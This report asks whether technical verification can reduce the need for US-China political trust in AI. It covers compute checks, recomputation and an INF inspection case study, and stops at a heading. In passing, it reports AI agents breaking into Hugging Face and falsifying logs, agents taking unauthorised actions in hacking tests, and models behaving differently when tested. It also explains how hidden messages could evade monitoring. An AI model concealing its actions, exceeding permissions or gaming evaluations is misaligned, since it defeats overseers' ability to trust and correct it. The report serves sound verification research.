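# Can technical verification reduce the need for political trust in AI development?

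## The question and the terms it needs

AI verification means checking a government's or company's claims about its AI against evidence that does not depend on its word. The claims may concern how many chips it owns, what it trained on them, which safety tests it ran or how a finished model behaves. AI verification draws on arms control, where hostile states have limited their weapons and then inspected each other, and on computer security, which has ways to prove facts about a machine to someone who cannot look inside it.

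Much of the writing on this question concerns the United States and China. Each might accept limits on its own AI if it could be sure that the other kept them too, but neither believes the other's word. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports that Donald Trump, in a CBS interview in November 2026, said he did not mind guardrails but opposed any rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position". He also said that China had no guardrails. China does have rules, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists it with the United States and the European Union among the powers whose oversight bodies audit AI systems. But Washington has no way to see whether those rules restrain the most advanced Chinese models. Later that month, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump announced that they would set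 up "joint guardrails". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he gave no details of what these would contain or how they would apply.

The problem would remain even if both sides had good intentions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), points out that a state that holds back alone loses ground to its rival. It also gains very little safety from some dangers. If carelessly built AI makes it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction, the careful state suffers along with the careless one. Companies face a smaller version of this problem whenever one spends two more months on testing and cannot see whether its competitors do the same.

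In this report, *verification* means any process that lets one party check another's claim using evidence that doesn't depend on the other's word. For example, an inspector might count the chips in a data centre instead of relying on the owner's declaration. *Political trust* means relying on another government's or company's goodwill when nobody can check its conduct, as when Washington accepts Beijing's promise about a laboratory that no outsider may enter. The *prover* is the party whose conduct is in question, and the *verifier* is the party that checks it. If Chinese inspectors visited a data centre in Texas, its American operator would be the prover and China the verifier. Under a mutual agreement, each side would play both roles.

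Political trust in this sense is narrower than trust in ordinary speech. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) paraphrases a well-known definition by the sociologist Diego Gambetta, in which trusting someone means thinking them likely enough to do good, or at least no harm, that cooperation is worth considering. Evidence can raise that estimate, so verification can produce trust in Gambetta's sense while replacing some of the trust needed in the narrower sense. People who hope verification will build trust may therefore want the same inspections as people who hope it will make trust less necessary.

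### Checking one's own system and checking a rival's

Computer scientists and arms controllers use "verification" to mean different things. Trager (2025), in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, describes the computer scientist as examining a system that she controls. She can check what it has been doing, and she wants to know whether she built it correctly. The arms controller tries to determine the properties of a system that another party controls. That party decides what to show, may profit from deceit, and at best is trying to signal honestly that the system complies with the agreement.

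Checking a rival's AI system involves all the difficulties of checking one's own, and adds others. A developer cannot prove to a foreign inspector what it cannot establish about its own model, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that many properties of the most advanced models are hard to verify directly, even for the people who made them. The inspector also has to determine whether the model being tested is the one in use, whether the instruments have been tampered with, and whether there are any undeclared data centres.

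The strictest form of verification in computer science is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a technical claim is true under stated assumptions. Very little of what an arms controller wants to know can be proved this way. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" more loosely, to cover claims that evidence can show to be likely or unlikely, and most later writers on AI agreements also need this looser sense.

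Trager also gives a reason why safety research alone is not enough. Competing developers each choose how much safety to give up for performance, for instance by cutting the testing time before a release. Suppose a researcher finds a way to make systems safer at every level of performance. Each developer could keep the full gain in safety, but has a reason to give up some of it for more performance. If each could be sure that the others were keeping the gain as safety, it could do the same without falling behind.

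### What leaves a trace

A developer makes a model by training it. Thousands of specialised chips process enormous quantities of text and other data, often for months, and adjust billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the model's outputs. Running the finished model, called inference, means using those weights to compute an answer to a request. Most chips that can train a model can also run one. Evaluating a model means giving it tasks and scoring its outputs.

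The part of this that an outsider can see is the computing power, or compute. Training a leading model takes large data centres, and the amount of compute involved has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, according to the UN board. A single company, TSMC, manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors can count chips and measure how many operations they perform per second. The work itself also shows from outside: large-scale training needs very fast connections between chips, and its power draw can differ from that of other uses. MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 paper on verifying AI agreements proposes to exploit both signs. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth, so the agreements it has in mind are strict ones.)

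A model's abilities leave no such marks. The model is a file of numbers that its holder can copy at almost no cost, and the file looks much the same whether or not the model can design a pathogen. Researchers study models' inner workings, but the UN board judges their techniques inadequate for proving anything reliable about those workings to another party. Training compute serves as a stand-in for ability, which MIRI considers useful but imperfect. Better algorithms keep changing how much ability a given amount of compute produces. Somebody has to test a model to find out what it can do.

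A *capability* is what a model can do when someone makes it try, such as writing working attack code on request. A *propensity* is what a model tends to do when left to choose. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, tried to conceal the break-in by falsifying logs. Breaking in showed a capability, while falsifying the logs points to a propensity if nobody had told the agents to do it.

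*Test data* are the questions, tasks and scoring rules that evaluators use to assess a model. One example is AILuminate, a collection of safety prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons. Evaluators have good reason to keep some prompts secret, because a developer who has seen them can train a model to pass.

### From a political goal to a verdict

To determine whether a rival has kept its word, governments choose a goal, state a claim that evidence could refute, gather the evidence, and judge it. Here is how these four steps would apply to two possible agreements.

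| Step | A limit on training | A limit on release |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the goal | Neither state trains models much larger than today's | Neither state releases a model that would help terrorists build a biological weapon |
| State a checkable claim | "This cluster ran only inference from January to March" | "This model scored below Y on the agreed weapons test" |
| Gather evidence | Chip logs, power readings, a sample of calculations run again | The test results, with proof that the tested model is the released one |
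| Judge it | Could a forbidden training run fit into the gaps? | Is a model that scores below Y safe to release? |

A *checkable claim* is a statement narrow enough for evidence to confirm or refute, like the one about the cluster. Brundage and colleagues list promises that AI developers make, from keeping to their own published rules on data use to acting in line with society's interests. An auditor could catch a company breaking its data rules, but it is hard to think of a record that would refute a promise to act in line with society's interests.

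A *red line* is a limit on what AI systems may do, or on how people may build or use them, that the parties agree not to cross. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. This resembles a red line, but it is still a goal. Before anyone could check compliance, the two governments would have to settle which actions are major and how much an officer must do to count as taking part, including whether approving forty targets an hour is enough. They would then have to find evidence that one military would let the other see.

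A *threshold* is the measured value at which a red line counts as crossed or a duty begins. For example, the two governments are planning a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. The technology-policy consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that they would have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.

Judging the evidence is a separate step because the same readings can support different verdicts. Brundage and colleagues borrow a scheme from the nuclear and aviation industries that separates the claim and the evidence from the argument linking them, which may be deterministic, probabilistic or qualitative. Suppose a cluster's power readings match inference on 97 days out of 100. Whether the other three days matter depends partly on an engineering question, how much training fits into three days, and partly on how large a chance of cheating the verifier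 will accept. A refusal to let inspectors in also needs interpreting. Baker and colleagues observe that the parties could presume it indicates a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or make refusal itself a breach of the agreement.

The dispute over AI verification is about which of these steps can become technical. Gathering evidence clearly can, at least in part, and nobody proposes making the choice of goals technical. It is less clear whether stating the claim and judging the evidence can be. Baker and colleagues are hopeful about the evidence, but they concede that a verifier could establish beyond doubt that a model took fewer than X operations to train, or scored below Y on a risk test, and still need a separate analysis to learn whether the rule addresses the danger. The release limit in the table is also only as reliable as the test behind it. MIRI wrote in 2026 that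 AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, so a score below Y may reflect a poor test. A limit on training avoids that problem, but it restricts the size of models when the parties' real concern is what models do.

### The 2020 report and after

The idea of building AI agreements on checkable claims goes back largely to a report by Brundage and colleagues, published in April 2020. Its 59 authors came from OpenAI, Google, universities and policy institutes, and the project grew out of a workshop in San Francisco a year earlier. They first planned to write about trust in AI development generally, but while reviewers were commenting on drafts, they narrowed the subject to claims that others can verify. Companies had by then issued many ethics principles, but these were not binding, and outsiders had little means of telling whether a company followed them. The report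 notes that air passengers trust an aircraft mainly because of the technologies, laws and institutions that keep it safe, rather than the manufacturer's publicity. For AI, it recommends outside audits, shared incident reports, audit trails in software, chips with security features, and precise accounts of the compute a project uses.

Most of the paper concerns companies and the public, but an appendix covers rival states. It describes hardware as "uniquely governable, at least in principle" because a chip performs a finite and known number of operations per second and must be made from physical materials, whereas code, data and models can be copied freely. The appendix describes this idea as exploratory and likely to face major practical obstacles. It also names four conditions that favour arms control: the line between permitted and prohibited weapons is clear, the weapon seems more horrible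 than useful, states can make sure that others comply, and the agreement needs few states to work. Better verification provides only the third. The paper acknowledges that AI does badly on the first because it has so many uses, and that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

Brundage has since moved to the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which in August 2026 reported on a trial of one of the 2020 proposals, the use of secure hardware. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI tested a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on unused AILuminate prompts. The prompts and the model's weights entered a secure enclave in encrypted form. An enclave is a sealed area of a computer whose contents even its operator should not be able to read. Both sides had approved the code that would run there, and neither could see what the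 other had supplied. The trial is a real advance on a list of recommendations, but Google and AVERI both wanted it to succeed, and the enclave was Google's. Between hostile governments, an enclave would have to withstand attack by an intelligence service, and the UN board doubts that current confidential computing is secure against everything a state can do.

Demand for such tools has since grown. According to Amodo's blog post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

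### Three positions

Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that rivals should build technical checks now, while trust is scarce, because the checks will reduce how much they need to trust each other. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) grants that where to place red lines will still be contentious. Others think a political understanding has to come first, and Dong's Tsinghua colleague Xiao Qian leans that way. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) calls the main obstacles to cooperation against AI misuse "less technical than political" and expects progress in official talks to depend on a minimum of mutual confidence. A third view is that the shared rules any check would enforce favour whoever wrote them. Dong makes this complaint too, describing "frontier threshold" and similar safety terms as tools of industrial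 policy that shield select firms.

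## The case for building verification before trust

Dong published her essay on 13 August 2026, nine days after Britain's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions during controlled tests of their hacking skills. The agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI and did no known harm. Dong accepts that advanced models create cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that governments are right to guard against them. She wants to explain why China and the United States still fail to work together on these risks.

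Her answer is that each government has a reason to discount what the other offers. Beijing cannot separate American safety assessments from the interests of the American companies whose closed models they cover. Washington takes little comfort from a safety pledge that no outsider can check, however sincere the people making it. Each position hardens the other. The usual advice is to rebuild trust first and cooperate afterwards, and analysts still give it. When American and Chinese officials agreed in September 2026 to keep talking about AI, George Chen of the advisory firm The Asia Group said in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that substance would come "only after mutual trust is built". Dong finds the logic of this advice sound but thinks it has the order wrong. Her own argument runs like this:

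1. Neither government will come to trust the other by waiting, because each has reason to doubt assurances it cannot check.
2. Rivals can cooperate without trust if they can check each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did.
3. AI developers can produce evidence that makes deception harder and more costly, without giving away their secrets.
4. The tools for producing this evidence are immature, and so are the tests and rules around them.
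5. Rivals should therefore build the tools now, while trust is scarce.

The second premise rests on the Cold War, when the superpowers used seismic monitoring, satellite images and on-site inspections so that neither had to depend on the other's good intentions. Ronald Reagan's slogan for this was "trust, but verify". The On-Site Inspection Agency, which carried out the American inspections, later called it the concept behind the 1987 missile treaty. Despite the slogan's wording, the method is meant for states that have little trust in each other. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider strong verification crucial even if the motto has to be "distrust and verify".

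Dong has several kinds of evidence in mind for the third premise. Before release, third parties would test a model for its ability to write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge, deceive and manipulate. After release, the system would record which model ran, which tools it used and what it did, in a form that reveals any later tampering. Mathematical proof can sometimes settle whether code written by a model does what it should. Cryptography can let an outsider confirm that something happened without seeing the model's weights or data. Each of these covers less than it may seem to. A proof about one program doesn't show what else the model might write, and the records from one machine leave out whatever its owner ran on another.

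The fourth premise supports the conclusion only if there is a reason to begin now rather than wait for the tools to mature. Dong argues that the benchmarks and rules are far from settled, so scientists in China, the United States, Europe, Singapore and elsewhere can still work them out together. A second reason is that the research takes time. Scher and Thiergart found that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed would need years of research before anyone could use them. Governments that begin only when they want an agreement will spend those years without one, or with one they cannot check. If a government begins early and never signs an agreement, it loses only what it spent on the research.

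Dong calls it naive to hope that verification will take politics out of technology. People will go on disputing red lines, where test data come from, and which capabilities and propensities to restrain. She also thinks the record of arms inspections gives only limited guidance. Their designers assumed that states might try to evade them, and AI verification has to assume the same. But unlike a missile, a model may change its behaviour if it recognises a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and its developer may update it a week after the test.

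She concludes from these difficulties that checks must be continuous, independent and jointly designed. They must be continuous because an inspector can learn little about the next version of a model from a certificate for an earlier one. They must be independent because the rival already discounts a developer's assessment of its own product. And if one side designs the tests alone, the other will suspect that the tests favor that side.

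Joint design is the hardest of these demands to reconcile with the rest of her argument. She wants scientists from rival countries to decide which capabilities need testing and what evidence a developer must produce before release. These decisions overlap with the ones she expects to stay contentious. Both governments would also have to let their scientists do this work, even though they treat the subject as a matter of national security. Her proposal therefore needs enough political agreement for the scientists to work together, even if neither side trusts the other's promises.

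### How much detection is enough

Mechanisms that make deception "harder and more costly" can still leave considerable room for it, and how much depends on what a state stands to gain by cheating. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues compare the problem to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. They argue that without verification, states may be unable to make deals they would otherwise want.

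Suppose two states agree to restrain their AI, and mutual restraint is worth 3 to each of them (the numbers here are invented). A state that cheats without being caught gets 4, because it pulls ahead while the other holds back. A state that is caught cheating gets 1, because the agreement collapses and both race. If neither can see what the other does, each prefers 4 to 3 and cheats, so both race in secret and get 1.

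Let *d* be the probability of catching a cheater. If the other side complies, cheating is worth an average of 4(1 − *d*) + *d* = 4 − 3*d*, while complying is worth 3. Complying is therefore at least as good as cheating when *d* is at least 1/3, so an inspection system that misses two out of three violations could still sustain this agreement.

The required probability of detection, *d*, rises quickly with the value of undetected cheating. If that value is 10, perhaps because the cheater would gain a lasting military advantage, complying is at least as good as cheating only when 3 ≥ 10(1 − *d*) + *d*, so *d* must be at least 7/9, or about 78 per cent. In general, the required probability is (*C* − *R*)/(*C* − *P*), where *C* is the value of undetected cheating, *R* is the value of mutual restraint, *P* is the value of an open race, and *R* is greater than *P*.

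| Mutual restraint | Undetected cheating | Open race | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1 | At least 1/3 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | At least 7/9 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.5 | No probability is enough |

The state in the last row prefers an open race to mutual restraint. Even if inspectors were certain to catch it, it would get 3.5 from cheating and 3 from complying, and it would probably not sign an agreement at all. Better verification would not change the mind of a government that expects to win the race. Some Americans may see their country's position this way. Scher and Thiergart themselves allow that the United States might not need an international agreement, at least in the short term, if export controls and strong security around model weights preserved its lead.

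Delays and false alarms both raise the detection rate needed for everyone else. If inspectors catch a cheater only after it has gained a useful lead, getting caught might be worth 2 instead of 1, and *d* must then be at least 1/2 in the original example. This is a good reason for Dong's insistence on continuous checks. If inspectors wrongly accuse a compliant state one time in ten, and the agreement collapses each time, honesty is worth only 2.8, and *d* must reach 40 per cent. An inspector who raises the detection rate by treating every odd power reading as a violation could therefore leave the agreement weaker than before.

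### The factory gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The main precedent for inspection between rivals is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It also let each country post inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants.

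The Soviet Union had assembled the SS-20, a missile banned by the treaty, in the closed city of Votkinsk. It wanted to keep assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed, at the same plant. American inspectors had to tell the two missiles apart without entering the factory. According to the official history *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. The main differences were that the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and that the second stage measured 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25.

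On 2 July 1988, 24 American inspectors arrived at Votkinsk and 21 Soviet inspectors at Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II. Each country could keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates, day and night, for up to 13 years, and they could also patrol the perimeter. The Soviets stopped, measured and weighed large vehicles leaving the Magna site. At Votkinsk, the Americans could weigh and measure any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile and X-ray its contents. Soviet negotiators had themselves proposed using imaging devices. Eight times a year, the Americans could also pick a missile and have its canister opened.

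Opening only eight canisters a year could still deter cheating. Suppose, again for illustration, that 40 canisters leave the plant each year and inspectors have no other way to look inside. If one of them hides an SS-20, opening eight at random gives a one-in-five chance of finding it. If five do, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 69 per cent. A state that wants a useful secret arsenal has to hide several missiles and accept the higher risk. An AI cheater, by contrast, may need only one forbidden model, which it can then copy. But training that model could occupy thousands of chips for months, and each day would give inspectors another chance to notice.

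The X-ray system was ready in January 1990, but Soviet officials objected to its tape storage, operating procedures and radiation safety. In March they moved three loaded railcars out of the American compound without letting the inspectors scan them. The inspectors measured by hand instead and had one canister opened. The American secretary of state, James Baker, protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, and the two governments sent experts to Votkinsk, where they spent five days revising the procedures. The scanner was running by the end of the month, 21 months after the treaty took effect. The rivals had set up working inspections before their best instrument was ready, and they needed diplomats to bring it into use.

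The gate inspections were one part of a larger system. By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 of them American and 1,846 Soviet, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). Over 13 years the United States carried out 851 inspections of all kinds, and the Soviet Union and its successor states carried out 540. A joint commission met 26 times in Geneva to settle procedures, and the parties amended its main agreement on inspections 16 times. The gate inspections could establish only whether banned missiles were leaving these two plants. Inspectors at the gates could not see what engineers were designing inside or what other factories were making.

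The inspections ended on 31 May 2001, although the ban on the missiles had no end date. American monitors had also been working at Votkinsk under another treaty, START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons. They were still there in March 2007, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency's fact sheet *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*. START did not allow X-ray images, but each SS-25 that left the plant now carried a unique identifier, which the monitors recorded.

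The INF Treaty collapsed in a dispute over a different weapon. Dahlgren's *United States Withdraws from INF Treaty* (2019) records that from 2014 Washington publicly accused Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, and that the Kremlin denied it. The American withdrawal statement, reproduced in Equipo Nizkor's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty on August 2, 2019* (2019), dates the Russian conduct back to at least the mid-2000s, by which time the INF inspectors had left. Keeping them at Votkinsk might not have helped, since they were there to look for ballistic missiles and would have seen a cruise missile only if it came through that gate.

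Trump announced in October 2018 that he would leave the treaty. He cited Russia's conduct and China's growing stock of intermediate-range missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. China had never been a party. Neither Washington nor Moscow then made a serious effort to save the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month*, and it lapsed in August 2019. By then the United States may have been close to the last row of the table. With China unrestrained, it had less to lose from an open race, and inspecting Russian factories could not have changed that.

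The INF record supports Dong's second premise well. Two hostile states watched each other's factories around the clock under rules they had designed together. The record supports her conclusion less well, because the inspectors arrived only after the two leaders had agreed on what to ban. Harack and colleagues argue that new ways to verify missiles had already widened the range of realistic deals, which helped make the treaty possible. But even if this research helped, it isn't evidence that the leaders would have reached a deal without wanting one. The long talks on banning nuclear tests are a better case for studying whether verification research or the desire for a deal came first.

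### How far the claim goes

Miles Brundage, lead author of the 2020 report on verifiable claims, made a version of the argument for building early before Dong did. He argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that developers and armies will cut corners on safety if they cannot show others that their AI is harmless, because they fear that rivals are doing the same. He suggests that rivals could share information in tit-for-tat steps as trust grows, so he expects trust and verification to develop together. He also warns that a military might learn how to prove its systems harmless and then decide that it prefers to look threatening.

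Supporters of building verification first make claims of very different strength. The most modest is that governments should have the option to use it. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, calls this "optionality" and argues that tools for proving claims about AI should exist before anyone has settled which rules to adopt. It is building a pilot system that repeats calculations to check them. Its partner in the field, the startup Lucid Computing, runs racks of chips on which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes both its failures and its successes. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommended in 2026 that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and called the benefit "option value".

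This version is hard to object to, but governments still can't entirely put off choosing rules. Amodo concedes that some tools work for only one kind of claim, and it asks companies and governments which claims matter most. A device that shows a cluster is running only inference, for example, doesn't show what the model on it can do. A government that pays for only one set of tools has already made part of its choice of rules, so keeping every option open will mean paying for several.

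In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues claim somewhat more. They hold that verification can help countries pursue shared safety commitments with more confidence that others are keeping them, and that this could widen the scope for cooperation on dangers that cross borders. The paper, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026, has twelve authors, including both Chinese and Western researchers. It describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and notes that the methods differ in maturity. It does not settle how countries would come to share the commitments in the first place.

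The paper is also a small example of the joint work that Dong asks for. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) had already suggested verification research as suited to such cooperation. Testing hardware together is harder than writing a paper together, because each side would have to make sure that the other had not built a weakness into the equipment.

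Harack and colleagues go much further. They think states could verify many AI agreements today, and many more within a few years. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic: developers can train large models across many small data centres, algorithms improve fast, armies and intelligence services use AI in secret, and a treaty may have to cover even those uses. They judge that states could already verify agreements to pool AI resources, as well as agreements to share chips or knowledge of AI risks if the giver can tolerate some risk of misuse. They rate rules on what data centres compute as unverifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. They rate detailed rules for AI weapons lowest, with "very limited" verifiability now and "limited" verifiability after those five years. This is a problem for diplomats because the understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen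 concerned military AI.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argued on Fox News that the United States could not check whether China kept an AI commitment the way it had been able to check Soviet nuclear weapons. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Harack and colleagues agree that rules on data-centre computing can't be verified yet. They think a few years of engineering could change that, though their five-year rating is a forecast. Baker and colleagues are also hopeful, but they stress that developers have yet to build or stress-test much of the technology. If Sacks is right that verification is impossible today, that is a reason to do the research, provided that the United States would want an agreement it could check.

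Scher and Thiergart suggest that a government that cannot wait for the research could rely on inspectors. Physical access can often replace missing technology, as when foreign inspectors count the chips in a data centre and install cameras. They therefore think that states could verify many agreements even if they needed to do so very soon. But they assume strong political will from the start, and granting access is politically difficult, as it was when a host had to house 30 foreign inspectors beside a missile plant. This may be the best practical argument for building tools early, because the host doesn't have to let inspectors in if they can use a tool to check what they need from outside the building.

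An article in Lawfare argues that the United States and China could verify compliance with an AI treaty without revealing their secrets, much as AVERI tested a Google model without seeing its weights. The verifier would see only a result and proof that the right code had run on the right data. If the method works as described, it would remove one of the main reasons for refusing inspection. However, it covers only the computations a state has declared, so someone would still have to look for undeclared ones.

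The supporters' agreement should not count for too much, because they belong to a small field whose members work together, and some of them would receive the research money they call for. Brundage, Bucknall and MIRI's Aaron Scher all contributed to the Oxford report, and Saad Siddiqui helped write both the Safe AI Forum paper and the one on areas of cooperation. Dong's support is stronger evidence than another Oxford paper would be, because she reached a similar position at a Chinese institute that is critical of American safety policy.

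MIRI's proposal (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious use of verification. It calls for an international agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until developers can build it without catastrophic risk. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of training and bans dangerous research. Verification is central to the plan because the parties do not trust each other. How reliably it must detect cheating depends on what each government believes about superintelligence. A government that shared MIRI's fears would see little to gain from secretly building a system that might kill its own citizens, so even a modest chance of detection could deter it. A government that expected a superintelligence to obey it might value undetected cheating at 100 on the scale used above, and inspectors would then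 have to catch cheating 98 times out of 100.

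## How a rival's AI work could be checked

Governments that want to build verification tools early still have to decide what the tools should check. Amodo suggests three claims that would matter if the United States and China agreed to slow AI development:

- A cluster of chips is running only inference.
- The model in use is the same model that passed agreed tests.
- A training run is following agreed code and data.

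Training usually makes chips exchange far more data than answering requests does, which helps in checking the claim about inference. However, a cluster that runs only inference can still contribute to training. Developers now train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Producing those attempts is inference, so a developer could produce them on a cluster it had declared as inference-only and use them to train a model somewhere else.

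An online analysis, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, estimates how strict a check would have to be to prevent this. The options are to account for more than 95 per cent of the cluster's computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or check outputs so exactly that hidden messages could use less than 0.01 per cent of the outgoing capacity. Governments that adopted measures this strict early enough could probably gain at least a year, but developers could probably work around looser ones.

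Evaluators can record a hash of a model's weights when they test it, so that a verifier can later check whether the model in use is the one that passed. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes but does not reveal its contents. In a check called recomputation, the verifier takes a sample of the service's past answers, runs the same requests on the file with the recorded hash, and sees whether the answers match.

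Recomputation could also support the claim about training. The developer would record hashes of its code and data before the run and save the weights at intervals. The verifier would then repeat parts of the run. If the resulting weights matched the saved ones, that would show that the developer followed the agreed training procedure, though the procedure might still produce a dangerous model.

### Cankaya's design

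In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), MIRI researcher Naci Cankaya proposes a way for governments to check each other's AI work even if they would steal each other's secrets given the chance. Cankaya assumes that both sides have hackers as good as any in the world and that a cheater wants to stay hidden. Cankaya published the proposal as a working draft so that engineers and diplomats would point out its mistakes.

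Suppose a Chinese agency is checking a data centre in Texas, where a customer has asked a model to summarise a contract. The design would work like this:

1. The American operator and the Chinese agency make sure that data can enter and leave the monitored machines only through known cables. Guards and cameras watch the building, and sensors listen for radio or sound signals that could carry data past the cables.
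2. An optical splitter copies the traffic at the edge. One copy goes to the agency's network tap, a simple device that computes a hash of each group of data packets. The tap handles the text of the contract, but it may send only hashes out of the building.
3. The operator stores the original traffic and writes a manifest, which lists what each run of hashes represents, such as a customer's request or the model's answer.
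4. The agency picks some hashes at random and sends its choices in through a cable that carries data in only one direction.
5. The operator passes the original data for those hashes into a sealed room inside the data centre, along with the details needed to repeat the calculation. Computers in the room check the data against the hashes and the manifest, run the model again and compare the answers. They then check the work against the agreement's rules, for example that the model is on an approved list.
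6. If the computers agree, a signed verdict leaves the room. When nothing is wrong, it need contain only the hashes that passed.

The operator has to commit to a record of all its traffic before it learns which parts the agency will choose. If it later hands over altered data, the hashes won't match and it fails the check. If the data match but the repeated calculation gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the work, or a machine may have malfunctioned. Both governments would need a procedure for finding out which, and Cankaya does not specify one.

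Even if the traffic is hashed, an operator could hide messages in it by choosing the arbitrary numbers that computers attach to each connection, or by varying the gaps between packets. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, specify a gateway that replaces the numbers and changes the timing. The replacement numbers come from a coin-flip protocol, which produces random numbers that neither side can choose alone. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

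The gateway doesn't rewrite customers' requests, because that might make the answers worse. Someone could therefore send hidden instructions into the data centre inside ordinary-looking requests. Getting hidden results out would be harder if recomputation could reproduce every answer exactly, because any altered answer could then be detected.

### Avoiding chips that both sides must trust

A saboteur can hide a flaw in a chip that no known test will reliably find, so Cankaya avoids any chip that both governments would have to trust. In the sealed room, the United States and China each have their own computers, and a third party supplies another set. All three sets do the same work on the same data, and a verdict leaves the room only if their results agree.

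The parts that both governments must trust are much simpler. One kind of optical splitter is made of glass fibres fused together so that some of the light passes from one to another. It has no electronics, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. The fibre that carries hashes to China has a splitter too, which gives the American operator a copy of them. The operator computes the hashes from its own stored traffic and compares them with the copy to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else.

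The Chinese computers in the room still need fast chips to rerun a large model, and the fastest ones may be American. Cankaya proposes pairing a fast chip that China doesn't trust with a simple one that it does. The simple chip sends the customer's request to the fast one, then compares the result with the answer that the operator recorded. The fast chip can't fake a match because it never receives the recorded answer.

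### Getting exactly the same answer twice

Rounding complicates recomputation. Chips keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, if a chip that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. A model performs billions of such additions, and AI engineers often treat the small differences in its output as random noise.

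A verifier that accepts approximate matches gives a cheater some room to hide messages in the noise. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that most of the noise isn't random. In tests with two widely used programs for running models, repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results when the chip model, software, number format, division of work between chips and batch size (the number of requests a chip processes together) stayed the same. The exception was a routine used with some compressed models, in which parts of the chip add their results to a shared total in an order that can vary. Of the conditions that matter, only the batch size changes while a service is running, so the operator needs to log just one extra number for each pass through the model.

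Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four kinds of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor, so a verifier could repeat a calculation without owning the same chips. Most of the tests covered separate parts of a small, four-billion-parameter model, though one ran the whole model. The program is a proof of concept and is not yet fast.

Rounding can reveal work that the operator left out of its log, because adding a request to a batch often changes the rounding of the others. But when the tested models read inputs of more than about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the batch size stopped affecting the rounding. A verifier that relied on rounding alone could miss an extra request at those lengths.

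One commenter on Cankaya's draft objected that exact repetition requires every part of the software to behave predictably, and that any update could break it. After Cankaya described the experiments, the commenter dropped the objection for inference but maintained it for training.

### Why training is harder to check

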